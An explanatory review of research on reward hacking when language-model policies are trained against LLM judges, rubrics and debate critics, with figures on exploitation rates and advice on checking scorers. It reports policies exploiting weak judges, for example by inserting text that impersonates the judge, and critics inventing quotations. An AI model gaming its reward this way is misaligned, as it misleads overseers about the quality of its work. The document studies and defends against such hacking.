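They trained policies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then regraded the policies' answers with the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% of both.

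Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just gained credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

If a policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. These figures probably understate the problem, since a wrong credit isn't counted if even one panel member accepts it.

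The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end of training.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as gpt-oss-120b, but both judges made much the same kinds of mistakes. Of the 53,447 wrong credits, 36% were for meeting only part of a criterion, 35% were for something the answer only implied or left out, and 29% were for a related idea or merely the right topic.

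A better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. On medical questions, the panel compared answers from the untrained policy and the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

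The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded correctness or leaving out something undesirable. The trained policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational and comes from one run per setting, and the verdicts without rubrics also came from language models. But language models often favour longer answers, so that bias is unlikely to explain why they preferred the shorter ones here.

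### Criteria that a smaller judge can apply

To check whether an answer accurately explains why water expands when it freezes, a judge has to know the explanation. If the rubric criterion mentions hydrogen bonding, the judge only has to look for that idea in the answer. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts as much of this knowledge as possible into the rubric. Broad requests make that difficult, so it rewrites the requests too.

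Four strong models answer each request, and a language model extracts the key points from their answers. It then rewrites the request as a specific scenario whose answer depends on one or two of those points. To write the criteria, it compares a strong model's answer with the policy's and looks for what the policy missed. A filter keeps the prompts on which the policy meets 20% to 50% of the criteria.

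Narrowing a request without key points can remove the reward signal. In one example, a question about safe testosterone levels became a question about a figure in a particular guideline. Each of the policy's four answers failed all six criteria, so they all scored the same. With key points, 10 of 13 criteria separated the answers.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter policy with three judges, keeping the prompts and rubrics the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in the final tests.

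| Judge in training | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The 32-billion-parameter judge did about as well as the much larger ones. But training lasted only 60 steps, which may be too short for a policy to learn to exploit a weak judge's errors. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a different model of similar size, wrongly credited 37% of medical criteria. That model received the whole rubric in one prompt, whereas QUBRIC's judge checks each criterion separately. The separate checks, the more concrete criteria or the choice of model could each explain QUBRIC's better result.

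An experiment with a shopping assistant shows how developers can repair a gap in a rubric. Criteria written for each request raised the assistant's average helpfulness from 54.8 to 69.7, but they also raised the rate of duplicate recommendations from 2.8% to 13.2% and the rate of invented product identifiers from 11.3% to 29.5%. After the researchers added five general criteria aimed at these faults, the rates fell to 1.6% and 7.7%, while helpfulness fell only to 68.8. The repair depended on measuring the faults separately, because the original reward had risen as the faults became more common.

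### Adding an opponent

A critic can point out errors that a judge would otherwise miss. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed fixed during training, read each solution and its criticism, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

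Without a critic, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its answers. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

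(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap, or about two percentage points.

This result depended on limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words and on training the critic alongside the solver. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, and a fixed critic did no better than no critic. Debate training also used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning may explain part of the delay in exploitation, though it wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak. Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite error, and they expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to detect in subjective tasks.

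They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge sooner, but when the solver could reply to the critic, accuracy was almost as high as with the standard judge and no reply. However, the critic often invented quotations from the solution.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic improves a judge's verdicts on code and logic problems, without training a policy. The critic helped in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often than it did without the critic, and rejected correct ones about as often. The critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic had no clear advantage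 and the judge tended to repeat its claims without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can run the same comparison with little compute before training.

### What to check before training

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the damage a scorer does depends less on its overall error rate than on whether the policy can learn to trigger its errors. In one study they cite, a policy trained with rewards reversed on 40% of questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" cut accuracy on arithmetic tasks to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

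When errors are random, the learning signal shrinks roughly in proportion to

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

where the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the scorer rejects. Rates of 20% and 10% give a J of 0.7, so the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction. J offers no such reassurance about errors that the policy can trigger at will.

Developers should therefore test a scorer on whole tasks left out of its training, as well as on new examples of familiar tasks. They can also collect the policy's wrong answers and count how many the scorer accepts for each kind of error. Adding content-free answers to this test covers exploits that the policy doesn't produce yet. If a judge uses a rubric, comparing answers without it can reveal criteria missing from the rubric.

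A scorer that accepts none of 300 wrong answers could still have a true false-positive rate of about 1%. In a training step with 8,192 outputs, half of them wrong, it would then reward about 40 wrong answers.

### What to check during training

The false-positive rate can change as the policy changes, so developers need to measure it again on newer outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

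*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a routine for monitoring a training run. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the policy's answers to prompts unlike those in training. The researchers track the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. They also track the training reward, because a supposed remedy for hacking may simply slow learning.

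Where a strong second judge is too expensive, the policy's own probabilities can help. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it were given the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it was no use for deciding when to stop. However, the gap measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

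Some monitoring methods directly examine the policy's outputs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces an automated auditor that checks answers written during training for hacking. Gupta and Joshi report that it flagged all six hacked runs. The biases in that experiment were planted, so the auditor may do worse on errors that arise without being planted.

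A trusted measure can also supply part of the reward, but it may have to do so often. In the experiments with planted triggers that Gupta and Joshi describe, using a correct checker every tenth step was enough to turn a permanent stall in learning into a delay. Preventing a complete collapse required a correct checker every second step, and the policy still kept producing the trigger.

If the trusted measure is another language model, people still need to read some of the answers, which is how Liu and colleagues found the deception in their experiments with reasoning judges. The highest-scoring answers are a good place to start, because a successful exploit should be common among them.
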